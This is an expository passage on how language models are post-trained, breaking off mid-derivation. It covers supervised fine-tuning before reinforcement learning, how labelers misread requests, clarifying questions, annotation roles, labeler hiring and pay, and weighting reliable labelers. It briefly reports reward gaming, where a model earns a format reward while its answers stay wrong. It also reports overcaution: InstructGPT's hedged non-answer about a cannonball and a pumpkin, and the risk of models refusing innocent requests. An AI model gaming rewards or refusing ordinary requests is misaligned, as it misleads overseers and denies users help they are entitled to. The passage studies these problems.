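Verma describes a search agent, a model that answers questions by sending queries to a search engine, that started reinforcement learning too early. Its first queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check and the reward stayed flat. Verma then fine-tuned the model on a few hundred well-formed examples. After that, some attempts passed and others failed, so the same reward function gave them different scores.

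The cause is less clear in Verma's first mathematics run, where the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Verma attributes this in one chapter to the missing round of supervised fine-tuning and in a later chapter to a task that was far too hard for the model. Both explanations fit a model that never succeeded, but they suggest different remedies. Verma reports that starting with an easier task fixed the problem.

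A flat reward does not always mean the model needs demonstrations. Verma had limited answers to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, to 256 tokens, which cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3 percent were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of a maximum of about 3.

Developers sometimes add a small separate reward for the right format to help training start. Verma warns that the model may then earn this reward while its answers stay wrong. Verma recommends rewarding the format only when the answer is also correct, and training on demonstrations first if the model cannot produce the format at all.

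Verma advises skipping the extra fine-tuning if a model already produces well-formed answers, some right and some wrong. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model started at 81.7 percent and reached 94.6 percent after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. However, Verma's starting models already followed instructions, so these runs concern an additional round of imitation for a particular task. Verma ran them alone on a small budget, and they are better evidence of how training can fail than of how often it fails.

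### Why a better SFT model can be a worse start

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model with the highest test score is the best one to use as the starting point for reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on worked mathematics solutions, ran GRPO on mathematics problems, and measured the results on seven benchmarks. This took more than a million GPU hours.

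The scores before and after reinforcement learning were related, but not closely. For models based on Llama 3 8B, the SFT score accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the final score. Mistral NeMo 12B's SFT score kept improving through four passes over the same examples, but its final score stopped improving after two. For Qwen3 4B, repeated passes raised the SFT score well above the base model's but lowered the final score. In some cases, a model that skipped this supervised fine-tuning ended up substantially better.

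Training on the shortest solutions also raised SFT scores faster than training on a random selection, but led to clearly lower scores after reinforcement learning. Short solutions were closer to what the model already wrote, so it could learn them quickly without learning much about harder reasoning.

An average score can hide this because it does not show which problems the model could still learn to solve. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40 percent of the time. The first has the higher score, but its answers to any given problem are all right or all wrong, so GRPO gives it no training signal. The second produces both right and wrong answers to every problem and could improve on all of them.

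Pass@k measures the difference. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If a model writes $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If one answer in 256 is correct, Pass@1 is 0.4 percent and Pass@64 is 25 percent. In the two-model example, the first model's Pass@k stays at 50 percent however many answers it writes, while the second's comes very close to 100 percent at $k=64$.

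Kang and colleagues found that Pass@64 predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning better than the ordinary score did. When they compared different sets of training examples, Pass@64 had a rank correlation with the final result of 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for the ordinary score. When they varied the number of examples and passes within one dataset, the loss on held-out solutions also predicted the final result well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.90. A sharp rise in that loss meant the model had less to gain from reinforcement learning. The loss could not rank models trained on different datasets, because each dataset had its own held-out solutions.

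Some repetition still helped. In most experiments, two passes over half the examples worked better than one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. This partly agrees with Kopiczko and colleagues' results. A developer who plans to use the SFT model as it is may benefit from many more passes than one who plans to continue with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's choices for InstructGPT fit this pattern, with 16 passes for the standalone SFT models and two for those that went on to reinforcement learning.

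These experiments covered only mathematics and one reinforcement learning algorithm. The Llama and Mistral models were "Instruct" versions, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions. Only Qwen3 started as a base model, and Kang and colleagues treated its results as illustrations because different SFT runs led to nearly the same final score. The study is therefore strong evidence against choosing a starting model by its SFT score alone, but weaker evidence for starting from a base model.

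### The order of training today

Most openly described recipes still begin with supervised fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues give the usual order for reasoning models as supervised fine-tuning, sometimes direct preference optimization (DPO), and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Tülu 3 used all three stages.

Other recipes return to imitation after reinforcement learning. Verma describes Qwen3's order as fine-tuning on long worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then a fusion stage that combines its reasoning and direct-answer modes, and finally more general reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 4 as an example of alternating between the two methods. Researchers have also tried combining them into a single objective, but as of October 2025 this had not replaced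 the usual sequence.

Developers disagree more about how much imitation to use. Kang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 report in support of an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's Llama 4 report for its warning that too much can restrict later reinforcement learning. They also cite Mistral's report on its Magistral reasoning models, in which using both stages worked better than either alone. They describe another 2025 study in which researchers wrote demonstrations meant to encourage a model to explore. The model's score was lower after supervised fine-tuning but higher after reinforcement learning.

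## Why labelers can misjudge what users want

Kang and colleagues could mark their models' answers right or wrong because mathematics problems have correct answers. For most other requests, a good answer depends on who is asking and why. A labeler writing a demonstration seldom knows either, and so has to guess what the user wants.

### From a want to a demonstration

Suppose a woman has drafted an email to a client and worries that it sounds rude. She pastes it into an assistant and types "make this email better". She doesn't mention her worry, because it is already on her mind.

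If the developer picks her prompt for training, a labeler sees the draft and those four words. The labeler thinks the email is too long, and the researchers' guidelines discourage long, rambling answers, so the labeler cuts the draft by half. The new email is well written but even more abrupt than the original. A model trained on many demonstrations like this one will tend to shorten emails when people ask for better ones.

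The user's prompt left out her reason for asking, so the labeler had to guess and guessed wrong. The guidelines supported the guess. The developer might also have left her prompt out of the training data, in which case the model would have learned only from other people's requests.

OpenAI's labelers marked 5.1 percent of the prompts in InstructGPT's demonstration training set as ambiguous, and 7.9 percent of those in the reward model's training set. But labelers can only mark ambiguity they notice. For the AmbigQA dataset, its creators took questions that people had typed into a search engine and looked for every plausible answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) describes a random sample of 1,000 of these questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 readings each. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.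 A labeler who knew of only one of these films would think the question was clear and answer it. OpenAI's prompts and AmbigQA's questions are of different kinds, so the rates are not directly comparable, but OpenAI's figures are probably too low.

### Which requests become training prompts

Most of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for the reward model asked for open-ended writing, such as stories and advertisements (45.6 percent), or brainstorming (11.2 percent). Chat made up 8.4 percent, rewriting 6.6 percent and summarization 4.2 percent.

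These shares don't describe the demonstrations, because labelers had written about nine in ten of the prompts in that set. Those prompts had no outside user to misread, so a labeler had to imagine what someone might want. Demonstrations averaged 88 tokens for customers' prompts and 38 for labelers' prompts, so the 11 percent of prompts that came from customers accounted for about 22 percent of the answer text.

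To test how much the choice of tasks matters, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language datasets, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets favor tasks that are easy to score and lack the variety of real users' requests.

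InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning, so those two figures don't isolate the effect of the data. The SFT model is a better comparison because it learned only from demonstrations. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to it 29.8 percent of the time and the T0 model to it 26.8 percent of the time. Training on about 13,000 demonstrations therefore worked better than training on a million examples of less relevant tasks. Some of the advantage may come from the judges, since the labelers who compared the answers were on the same team that wrote the demonstrations.

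Researchers outside AI companies had little data on real use until 2023, when a group began offering free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the first million conversations, from about 205,000 IP addresses. An automatic classifier sorted a sample of 1,000 English conversations by first request. Help with writing made up 61.9 percent, followed by analysis and explanations of decisions (13.6 percent), coding (6.7 percent), factual questions (6.3 percent) and mathematics (6.1 percent).

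Zhao and colleagues also compared WildChat with popular fine-tuning datasets, but not by type of task. A model wrote the prompts in Alpaca, experts wrote those in Dolly, and a crowd of contributors wrote those in Open Assistant.

| Dataset | Source of prompts | Average user message, in tokens | Average exchanges per conversation | User messages flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A model | 20 | 1.00 | 0.01% |
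| Dolly | Experts | 110 | 1.00 | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | Crowd of contributors | 33 | 2.34 | 0.53% |
| WildChat | Users | 296 | 2.54 | 6.05% |

The real users in WildChat wrote much longer messages on average, although a few very long ones raise the average. They also made follow-up requests and asked for things that people writing examples for a dataset rarely ask for, many of them sexual. In a plot of 10,000 first messages from each dataset, arranged by similarity of meaning, WildChat covered nearly all the area that the other datasets covered and some that they did not.

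WildChat is also biased toward people who would look for a free, anonymous chatbot on a site for machine learning developers. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, had different users. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing both, found a cluster of requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A larger release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in that period and used only conversations from before September 2024.

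The best record of ordinary use is OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used a model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts from May 2024 to June 2025. By the end of that period, users sought practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice, in about 29 percent of messages, information in 24 percent and help with writing in 24 percent. Programming accounted for only 4.2 percent of messages over the whole period. The sample left out business accounts and products built on OpenAI's API, where programmers do much of their work.

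In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarize text they had supplied. These requests made up roughly 16 percent of all messages in mid-2025, compared with 11 percent for rewriting and summarization in InstructGPT's data, though the categories don't match exactly. Labelers may find such requests especially hard to interpret because, while someone who asks for a story about a bear has described most of what they want, someone who pastes in an email may not mention its recipient, its purpose or what they think is wrong with the draft.

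The mix also changes quickly. Writing had made up 36 percent of ChatGPT messages a year earlier, and requests for information only 14 percent. A developer who collects prompts once and trains on them for years will therefore be using an outdated sample of what users want.

### Reading a stranger's request

InstructGPT's labelers were told to skip very unclear prompts, which kept some of the worst guesses out of the data. But this rule doesn't help when a labeler misreads a prompt and thinks it is clear, as can happen with the email request.

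Labelers' lack of context also made harm hard to judge. OpenAI at first asked labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because they had to speculate too much about how someone would use the answer. For example, toxic text would be harmful in a customer-service chatbot but useful to a team building a toxicity filter. OpenAI had labelers answer narrower questions instead, such as whether an answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

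To find out how well an outsider reads someone's meaning, one has to ask the person who wrote the text. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) did this for emotions. It compared writers' own labels for their posts with labels from outside readers, who chose from 27 emotions and "neutral". The study measured the match with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two sets of labels agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.45 for people and language models alike, although the models did better than the people on most emotions. Naming an emotion is a different task from working out what a request is for, so these scores don't tell us how often labelers misread prompts. They do show that a writer's meaning can be hard to recover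 from the text alone.

Chatterji and colleagues measured how well outsiders agree about strangers' requests. Three OpenAI annotators read 149 messages from WildChat, each with up to ten earlier messages and a one-sentence summary of the context. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.60 on whether a user was asking for information, asking for a piece of work or just expressing something, 0.46 on the general topic, and 0.13 on whether the user seemed satisfied with the answer. For the satisfaction question, the annotators saw the user's next message but not the answer, which must have made it harder.

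Labelers need to see the earlier messages in a conversation because many requests make no sense without them. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who types "10 more" after asking for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. A labeler who saw only the last message could not tell what the user wanted.

Labelers' work is still hard when they have more information about the user. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally try out language models, annotators compared coding answers from the point of view of a described user and found the work difficult and exhausting. Some admitted skimming long answers and relying on rules of thumb. The problem was worst for prompts that included a user's particular requirements, because the prompts and answers were longer.

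### What the researchers' instructions add

Researchers also shape what labelers write, through their guidelines and their replies to questions. Some of InstructGPT's guidelines help keep labelers from misreading requests. The version for the final evaluations told labelers that a helpful answer addresses the question someone meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. It also warned them that "the president" might not mean the American president. Under the guidelines, an answer also should not invent context, such as an excuse for missing a meeting when the user only wants a polite reply to an email.

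For borderline cases, labelers had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. This test is easy to apply, but it replaces the user's wishes with the labeler's. For example, a labeler who likes short emails would choose the shorter one even if the user would prefer the longer one.

Instructions to labelers can also have unintended effects. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the pumpkin's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. The labelers may have favored cautious answers, and the reward model would have learned to do the same. Few users probably wanted that answer, since the pumpkin would almost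 certainly be destroyed.

In a section of the paper headed "Who are we aligning to?", the team said the models reflected the labelers who supplied the data, its own researchers, who instructed the labelers, and the customers whose prompts OpenAI used. Customers and the people who use their products can want different things. For instance, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its site as long as possible, while those people would rather get an answer and leave. The customers were also not typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI chose them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group toward people in the company's networks.

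Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They said that no system could suit everyone at once, and suggested models that users could adjust to the preferences of different groups. Such models could help when people's wishes differ consistently between groups. They would not help with the email, because the same woman might want a softer message on Monday and a shorter one on Tuesday.

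### Why labelers can agree and still be wrong

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another in 72.6 percent of comparisons. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, even though OpenAI had not given them the first group's screening test. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar check on the reward models. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained the models on comparisons from four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 percent of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4 percent for the labelers they were trained on. Guessing would be right half the time, so most of the models' improvement over chance carried over to new labelers.

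These results are good evidence that a few dozen people had not imposed their personal quirks on the model. But the second group of labelers saw the same prompts and lacked the same context, so they could easily make the same mistakes. Many comparisons also include an answer that is poor however the prompt is interpreted, such as one that rambles or makes up facts. Labelers can agree on these comparisons without agreeing about what the user wanted.

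Labelers can agree with each other and still disagree with many users, as the email request shows. Suppose that 60 percent of the people who type "make this email better" want a softer tone, 40 percent want a shorter text, and neither group is happy with the other edit. If every labeler reads the request as a call for a softer tone, the model will learn to soften every email and will fail the 40 percent who wanted a shorter one, however well it writes.

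More generally, let $u_i$ be the share of users who want reading $i$, and $m_i$ the share of labelers who choose it. If the model copies the labelers' proportions and cannot tell which kind of user it has, then

$$\text{users served}=\sum_i u_i m_i,\qquad \text{labeler agreement}=\sum_i m_i^2.$$

The second sum is the chance that two randomly chosen labelers pick the same reading. It does not contain $u_i$, so it cannot measure how well labelers understand users.

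| Labelers who choose a softer tone | Labelers who choose a shorter text | Agreement between two labelers | Users served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 58% |
| 60% | 40% | 52% | 52% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

Labelers all agree in both the first and last rows, but in the last they have chosen the less common reading. In the third row, their readings occur in the same proportions as the users' wishes, yet the model gives fewer people what they want than if it always softened the email. It softens the email for some people who wanted it shorter and shortens it for some who wanted it softer. Hiring labelers who resemble the users therefore doesn't solve this problem, although it might help the developer discover that both readings are common.

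Without a clue about which sender it has, the model can't serve more than 60 percent of these senders, however it divides its answers between the two readings. Real prompts often contain such a clue. If the draft opens with a complaint about the client's incompetence, its writer probably needs help with the tone. Some edits would also please both groups, so the true failure rate for such a request might be lower than 40 percent. But when the text gives no clue, the model can reliably find out only by asking.

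### Asking the user

A labeler can't contact the person who sent a prompt, but an assistant can ask its user a question. For the email, it could ask, "Do you want it softer or shorter?" Always softening the email would satisfy 60 percent of senders, so asking would satisfy more as long as fewer than 40 percent gave up instead of replying. However, the majority who wanted it softer would have to answer a question before getting what they would otherwise have got immediately.

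Models seldom ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie gave ten models the 1,000 AmbigQA questions and used another model to classify the replies. The ten usually answered more than 95 percent of the questions, whether or not the questions were ambiguous. The two Claude models were the most likely to ask for clarification, but did so on at most about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made all the models better at answering but even less likely to ask.

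When the researchers instead asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize ambiguity without acting on it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that labeled 70 percent of all questions ambiguous at random would catch about 70 percent of the ambiguous ones without recognizing anything. GPT-4 called far fewer questions ambiguous, identifying only 15 to 27 percent of the ambiguous ones but correctly judging about 90 percent of the clear ones. In the main test, the researchers also told models to answer the question directly, which would discourage them from asking a clarifying question.

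The models in the study were already old when it appeared in May 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest. More recent models may ask questions more often, but *Let Me Clarify* (October 2026) still describes the behavior as rare in practice.

Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people rate as helpful and does little to encourage models to admit uncertainty, but their experiment doesn't test this explanation. Demonstrations could also contribute. InstructGPT's labelers skipped prompts whose task was very unclear, so the model had few examples of good replies to such prompts. The guidelines for the final evaluations counted a request for clarification as helpful when an instruction was too confusing, but by then labelers were judging the models' answers rather than writing demonstrations.

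People often don't ask for clarification even when they can. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and language models in a task where one person tells another what to build. The human builders rarely asked directly about an ambiguous phrase. One who was told to do "the same thing" went ahead, then discovered that a lot of the work had to be mirrored. A language model given the phrase "the previous one", by contrast, asked which of two things it meant. Labelers may have the builders' habit, in which case they would write few clarifying questions even if nobody told them to skip unclear prompts.

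Newer methods train models to ask clarifying questions by working out which ones help. *Let Me Clarify* describes a method in which a model plays the user. The method scores each possible question by whether the final answer is correct, then uses DPO to favor useful questions and avoid unnecessary ones. Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training teaches a model to recognize ambiguity and respond with a question, and needs relatively little data. These methods still depend on guesses about users. If the simulated users always want their emails softened, the model will learn that it doesn't need to ask whether to soften them.

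*Let Me Clarify* also points out that a request can be ambiguous for one user and clear for another. Someone who has asked for softer emails all week doesn't want to be asked about tone again on Friday. A single demonstration cannot show the model when to ask a clarifying question and when to rely on what the user has already said.

Some users won't be able to answer a clarifying question. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives an example in which the user must explain that they meant the state that ruled a place in the 14th century to get the answer "the Holy Roman Empire". A user who doesn't know the history may not be able to say that. The assistant could instead answer several readings of the request and let the user choose. For the email, it could write one softer version and one shorter version. This works well for two readings with short answers, but a user with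 a long report would have to read two versions of it, and a question with ten readings would produce a very long reply.

### Whose judgment a labeler should express

A labeler has to write a response even when nobody can ask the user what they want. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom make clear whose judgment they want from labelers. He distinguishes three roles. Labelers can extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider. They can give evidence about something outside themselves, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they can have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave.

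The roles call for different hiring, instructions and checks. Coyne writes mainly about comparisons, but his distinctions apply to demonstrations as well.

| Role | Suitable labelers | Suitable check | Question for the labeler about the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Match with the developers' own labels | What would the developers call better? |
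| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among labelers | Are the statements in the email true? |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know what others want | Neither agreement nor the developers' labels | What do people who send this request usually want? |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither agreement nor the developers' labels | What should the assistant do with such requests? |

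Removing labelers who differ from the majority makes sense if labelers are extending the developer's judgment. If they are supposed to reflect the views of a varied population, the developer should expect them to disagree, and removing those labelers would throw away the information the developer wanted.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI chose labelers partly for their agreement with its researchers, and wrote in its paper that "we are aligning to our preferences". The classification fits how OpenAI chose labelers, but it leaves out the preferences of labelers and customers, which the paper also names. The project's stated aim was for the model to follow the user's intentions.

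Coyne allows that developers may want the model to track some outside standard. For example, a developer might have no opinion about an email except that its sender should get what she wants. Coyne says the developer should then choose labelers for their ability to track that standard, not for thinking like the developer. By that test, agreement with OpenAI's researchers was a reasonable qualification for labelers only to the extent that the researchers understood the customers.

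Coyne also criticizes InstructGPT's instruction to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because labelers could not tell whose idea of these qualities to use. This criticism is only partly fair, because the guidelines define helpful answers as ones that follow the user's intention, which is a clear standard even if labelers can't always meet it. But in borderline cases, where the choice of standard matters most, the guidelines instead ask labelers which answer they themselves would rather receive.

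Coyne recommends giving labelers different roles for different kinds of judgment. Whether a medication dose is correct is a question of fact, so labelers should give evidence, and the developer should choose labelers who know medicine. Whether song lyrics are offensive depends on what a community thinks, so labelers should give evidence of the community's views. For politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer, Coyne favors giving a representative group real authority. He would let developers decide whether their assistant sounds excited or neutral, because the product is theirs and no tone is objectively correct.

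The tone of the woman's email is different, because the email is hers and will go out under her name. Neither the developer nor a panel representing the public has a special claim to decide how she addresses a client. Labelers' judgments about tone are therefore best treated as evidence about preferences, with each labeler trying to predict what she and other senders want. A developer could check those predictions by asking a sample of senders what they had meant, which would reveal misreadings that labelers share and that agreement among them can't detect.

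## How human demonstrations are written and checked

Even when a labeler understands a request, the quality of the answer depends on whom the developer hires, what the instructions say, how much time the labeler has and whether anyone checks the work. Most developers publish little about any of this. In *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) reviewed a number of models whose parameters anyone can download. For the vast majority, the developers had released neither the demonstrations nor much documentation of them. Two better-documented projects are InstructGPT and PLLuM, a family of Polish language models that Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs funded in 2024.

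### Hiring and screening

OpenAI wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text, so it tested applicants. Applicants marked which prompts and answers in a set were sensitive, meaning likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and ranked several model answers to the same prompt. OpenAI compared these markings and rankings with its researchers' own. Applicants also answered a few sensitive prompts themselves, and the researchers graded their answers from 1 to 7. Finally, applicants said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used these responses to help put together a team that covered many groups. The rough cutoffs were 75 percent agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6, but Ouyang and colleagues say the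 final choice was subjective.

The test suits the later work of comparing answers better than the writing of demonstrations. Only one part involved writing, and every prompt in that part was sensitive. In the demonstration training set, labelers marked only 0.9 percent of prompts as sensitive, compared with 6.9 percent in the reward model's training set. The four criteria did not include knowledge of a subject such as programming or medicine.

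PLLuM hired more than 50 annotators on employment contracts. All had university degrees, most in linguistics or another humanities subject, and those who wrote technical demonstrations had degrees in computer science. The senior annotators who checked their work had doctorates.

In a voluntary, anonymous survey, OpenAI's labelers generally said they enjoyed the work, thought the pay was fair and appreciated the researchers' help, though some found the work repetitive. Only 19 people answered, about half the team, and unhappy labelers may have been less likely to reply. Three-quarters of the 19 were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

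### Instructions

OpenAI trained its labelers when they joined, gave them written instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers rewrote the instructions as the project went on, sometimes because labelers found them confusing or inconsistent.

While labelers were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the demonstrations followed a different standard from the one used to judge the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they had not yet worked out how to teach refusals. A model might learn to refuse innocent requests too, and different products need different limits.

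PLLuM's guidelines were much more detailed, and new annotators spent four weeks learning them. Answers had to be in correct, formal Polish even when the question was casual, unless the task called for an informal style. A quiz needed at least five questions and an answer key. A comparison of two products had to open with a short introduction, describe factual differences without judging which product was better, and end with a summary. If a user asked whether coffee is better than tea, annotators had to answer that it depends on the person.

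Rules like these help 50 people write in a consistent voice. With each rule, the project also decides once, for everybody, what users want. For example, PLLuM's rules require labelers to write neutral comparisons, even when they can see that someone choosing between two bicycles may want a recommendation.

Detailed rules for writing demonstrations helped the PLLuM project correct how its models write Polish emails. In a Polish email, the line after a greeting such as "Szanowny Panie," begins with a lowercase letter, and no comma separates the closing phrase from the signature. Many Poles ignore these conventions, and early PLLuM models switched between them and the English ones. Fewer than 100 well-written email demonstrations were enough to make the models follow the Polish conventions. A labeler who didn't know them would have passed on the same inconsistency that the models had learned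 from the web.

### Writing and review

Most of InstructGPT's demonstrations were short. Half the answers to prompts written by labelers had 18 tokens or fewer, and half the answers to customers' prompts had 39 or fewer. At least one answer to a customer's prompt was empty, so an occasional faulty answer apparently ended up in the dataset.

PLLuM's annotators also wrote over 3,500 long conversations, averaging about 12 turns each. Once the project had enough data to train an early model, some annotators talked to that model and corrected its replies before adding them to the dataset.

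Pęzik and colleagues had a senior annotator review every demonstration and send comments back to the writer, and the whole team met weekly to discuss current and new tasks. A senior annotator can catch a spelling mistake or a false statement in review, but will seldom notice that the writer misread the request. The team chose not to measure agreement between annotators, because agreement scores suit tasks with a definite answer, whereas two people can both write a good polite email without using any of the same sentences.

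Carefully written demonstrations also could not supply knowledge that a model lacked. Pęzik and colleagues tested their models on 600 questions about Polish language and culture. The base model of Llama 3.1 70B scored 38.7 percent after training on PLLuM's demonstrations, while Meta's own instruction-following version scored 47.8 percent. The score was 65.2 percent when the project continued pretraining the base model on about 150 billion tokens of Polish text before training it on the demonstrations.

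### Open datasets written by people

Three well-known public collections came from different groups of writers. Databricks, a software company, had its employees write the 15,000 demonstrations in Dolly. It wanted a dataset that businesses could use freely, which ruled out answers from models whose licenses restrict such use. Volunteers wrote Open Assistant's conversations and rated one another's messages, hoping to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. Hugging Face, an AI company, paid annotators to write No Robots and wanted no model-written text in it.

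The writers' reasons for taking part affect what they write. Volunteers pick topics that are fun to write about, and employees fit the writing around their other work. Paid annotators can be told to cover dull but common requests, such as rewriting a notice to tenants, which is one reason to pay for demonstrations.

Reusing existing examples takes less work than writing new ones, but they still need editing. The PLLuM project began by adapting about 6,500 examples from three older English datasets of questions with explanations. Many were simplistic, badly made or wrong. Annotators made them useful by correcting them and replacing foreign names and settings with Polish ones.

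### How labelers' habits get into the data

InstructGPT had about 40 labelers and 12,725 training prompts, an average of roughly 320 demonstrations per labeler. A labeler who likes to start answers with "Sure" or to give exactly five examples could therefore put that habit into the data hundreds of times. OpenAI also built several prompts from one labeler's instruction, which would have repeated such habits further.

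Geva, Goldberg and Berant examined this effect in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), using datasets of test questions that crowd workers had written for language models. They found that models had partly learned the writers' habits rather than the task. Models did better when the input identified the worker who had written a question, and they often did worse on questions from workers who had written none of the training examples.

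Labelers can also pick up habits from the instructions. Parmar and colleagues studied 14 datasets in *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2023) and found that workers often repeated patterns from the examples they were shown. If the sample questions all begin with "How many", a large share of the workers' questions will too. A model can then score well on the dataset's own test because it shares the pattern, but struggle with questions phrased differently. The study covered test questions rather than assistants' answers, but a labeler who is given a sample answer to imitate may copy its patterns in the same way. In its guidelines, the PLLuM project told annotators to rephrase questions on the same topic so that they would not all follow one pattern.

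### Pasting in a chatbot's answer

Since ChatGPT appeared, labelers have been able to have a chatbot write their demonstrations for them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked crowd workers to summarize the abstracts of medical papers and estimated that a third or more had used a language model. The share may be lower on a closely supervised team, because these workers were anonymous and paid per summary, and summarizing is easy to hand to a chatbot. But chatbots have become much better since 2023, so using them is now more tempting and harder to detect.

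A developer who pays for human writing but gets a chatbot's text is unknowingly training on the output of another company's model. The copied answers may be fluent and still teach the developer's model unwanted habits. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a Polish email in the style of GPT-4 that opens by hoping the message finds the professor in good health, a stock English opening that sounds odd in Polish.

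Chatbots influence even the labelers who don't copy from them. Pęzik and colleagues note that people now have to learn how a chatbot's answers usually sound before they can write demonstrations in that style. Their programming guidelines allowed annotators to consult answers from Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, if they thoroughly checked the code and the language. Permitted use like this is easier to control because the reviewer knows where the answer came from.

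### Paying for careful work

Pay can make all these problems worse. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats hiring annotators as a moral hazard problem, in which one side does the work and the other cannot directly see how much effort went into it. The paper is about people who compare answers, and it assumes, rather than measures, that annotators put in less effort when unmonitored. But the two difficulties it describes also apply to demonstrations. There is often no single correct answer to check an annotator's work against, and the finished model's performance is a poor measure of any one person's work because it comes late and reflects everybody's work at once.

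Some invented figures show how strong the temptation can be. A labeler earns $5 per demonstration and can write a careful one in 20 minutes or a careless one in 5. Careful work pays $15 an hour and careless work $60. Now let a reviewer read a share $s$ of the demonstrations, spot 80 percent of the careless ones and refuse to pay for them. Careless work then earns

$$60\,(1-0.8s)$$

dollars an hour. If the reviewer reads half the demonstrations, that is still $36. Careful work becomes the better choice only when the reviewer reads about 94 percent of them. A developer who checks less than that needs a heavier penalty, such as dropping labelers who are caught.

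By this reasoning, PLLuM was right to read everything. Employment contracts can help too, because labelers on a fixed salary earn nothing extra by rushing. Both are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to deal with unreliable labelers.

### Giving reliable labelers more weight

The most obvious remedy is to remove bad examples, which helped in the LIMA experiments, but a person or a program has to identify them first.

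Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, instead estimate how reliable each labeler is during training. Their method needs to know who produced each label but not which labels are right. It covers tasks with a fixed list of $K$ possible labels, such as deciding whether a comment is a personal attack. The method assumes that labeler $i$ gives label $y$ to question $x$ with probability

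$$\beta_i\,p_\theta(y\mid x)+\frac{1-\beta_i}{K}.$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability for the label, and $\beta_i$ is the labeler's reliability, from 0 to 1. In words, the labeler answers as the model would with probability $\beta_i$ and otherwise guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and all the reliabilities together to maximize the probability of the labels in the data.

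Taking the derivative of the logarithm shows how this protects the model. Each label has the same effect as in ordinary fine-tuning, multiplied by a weight:

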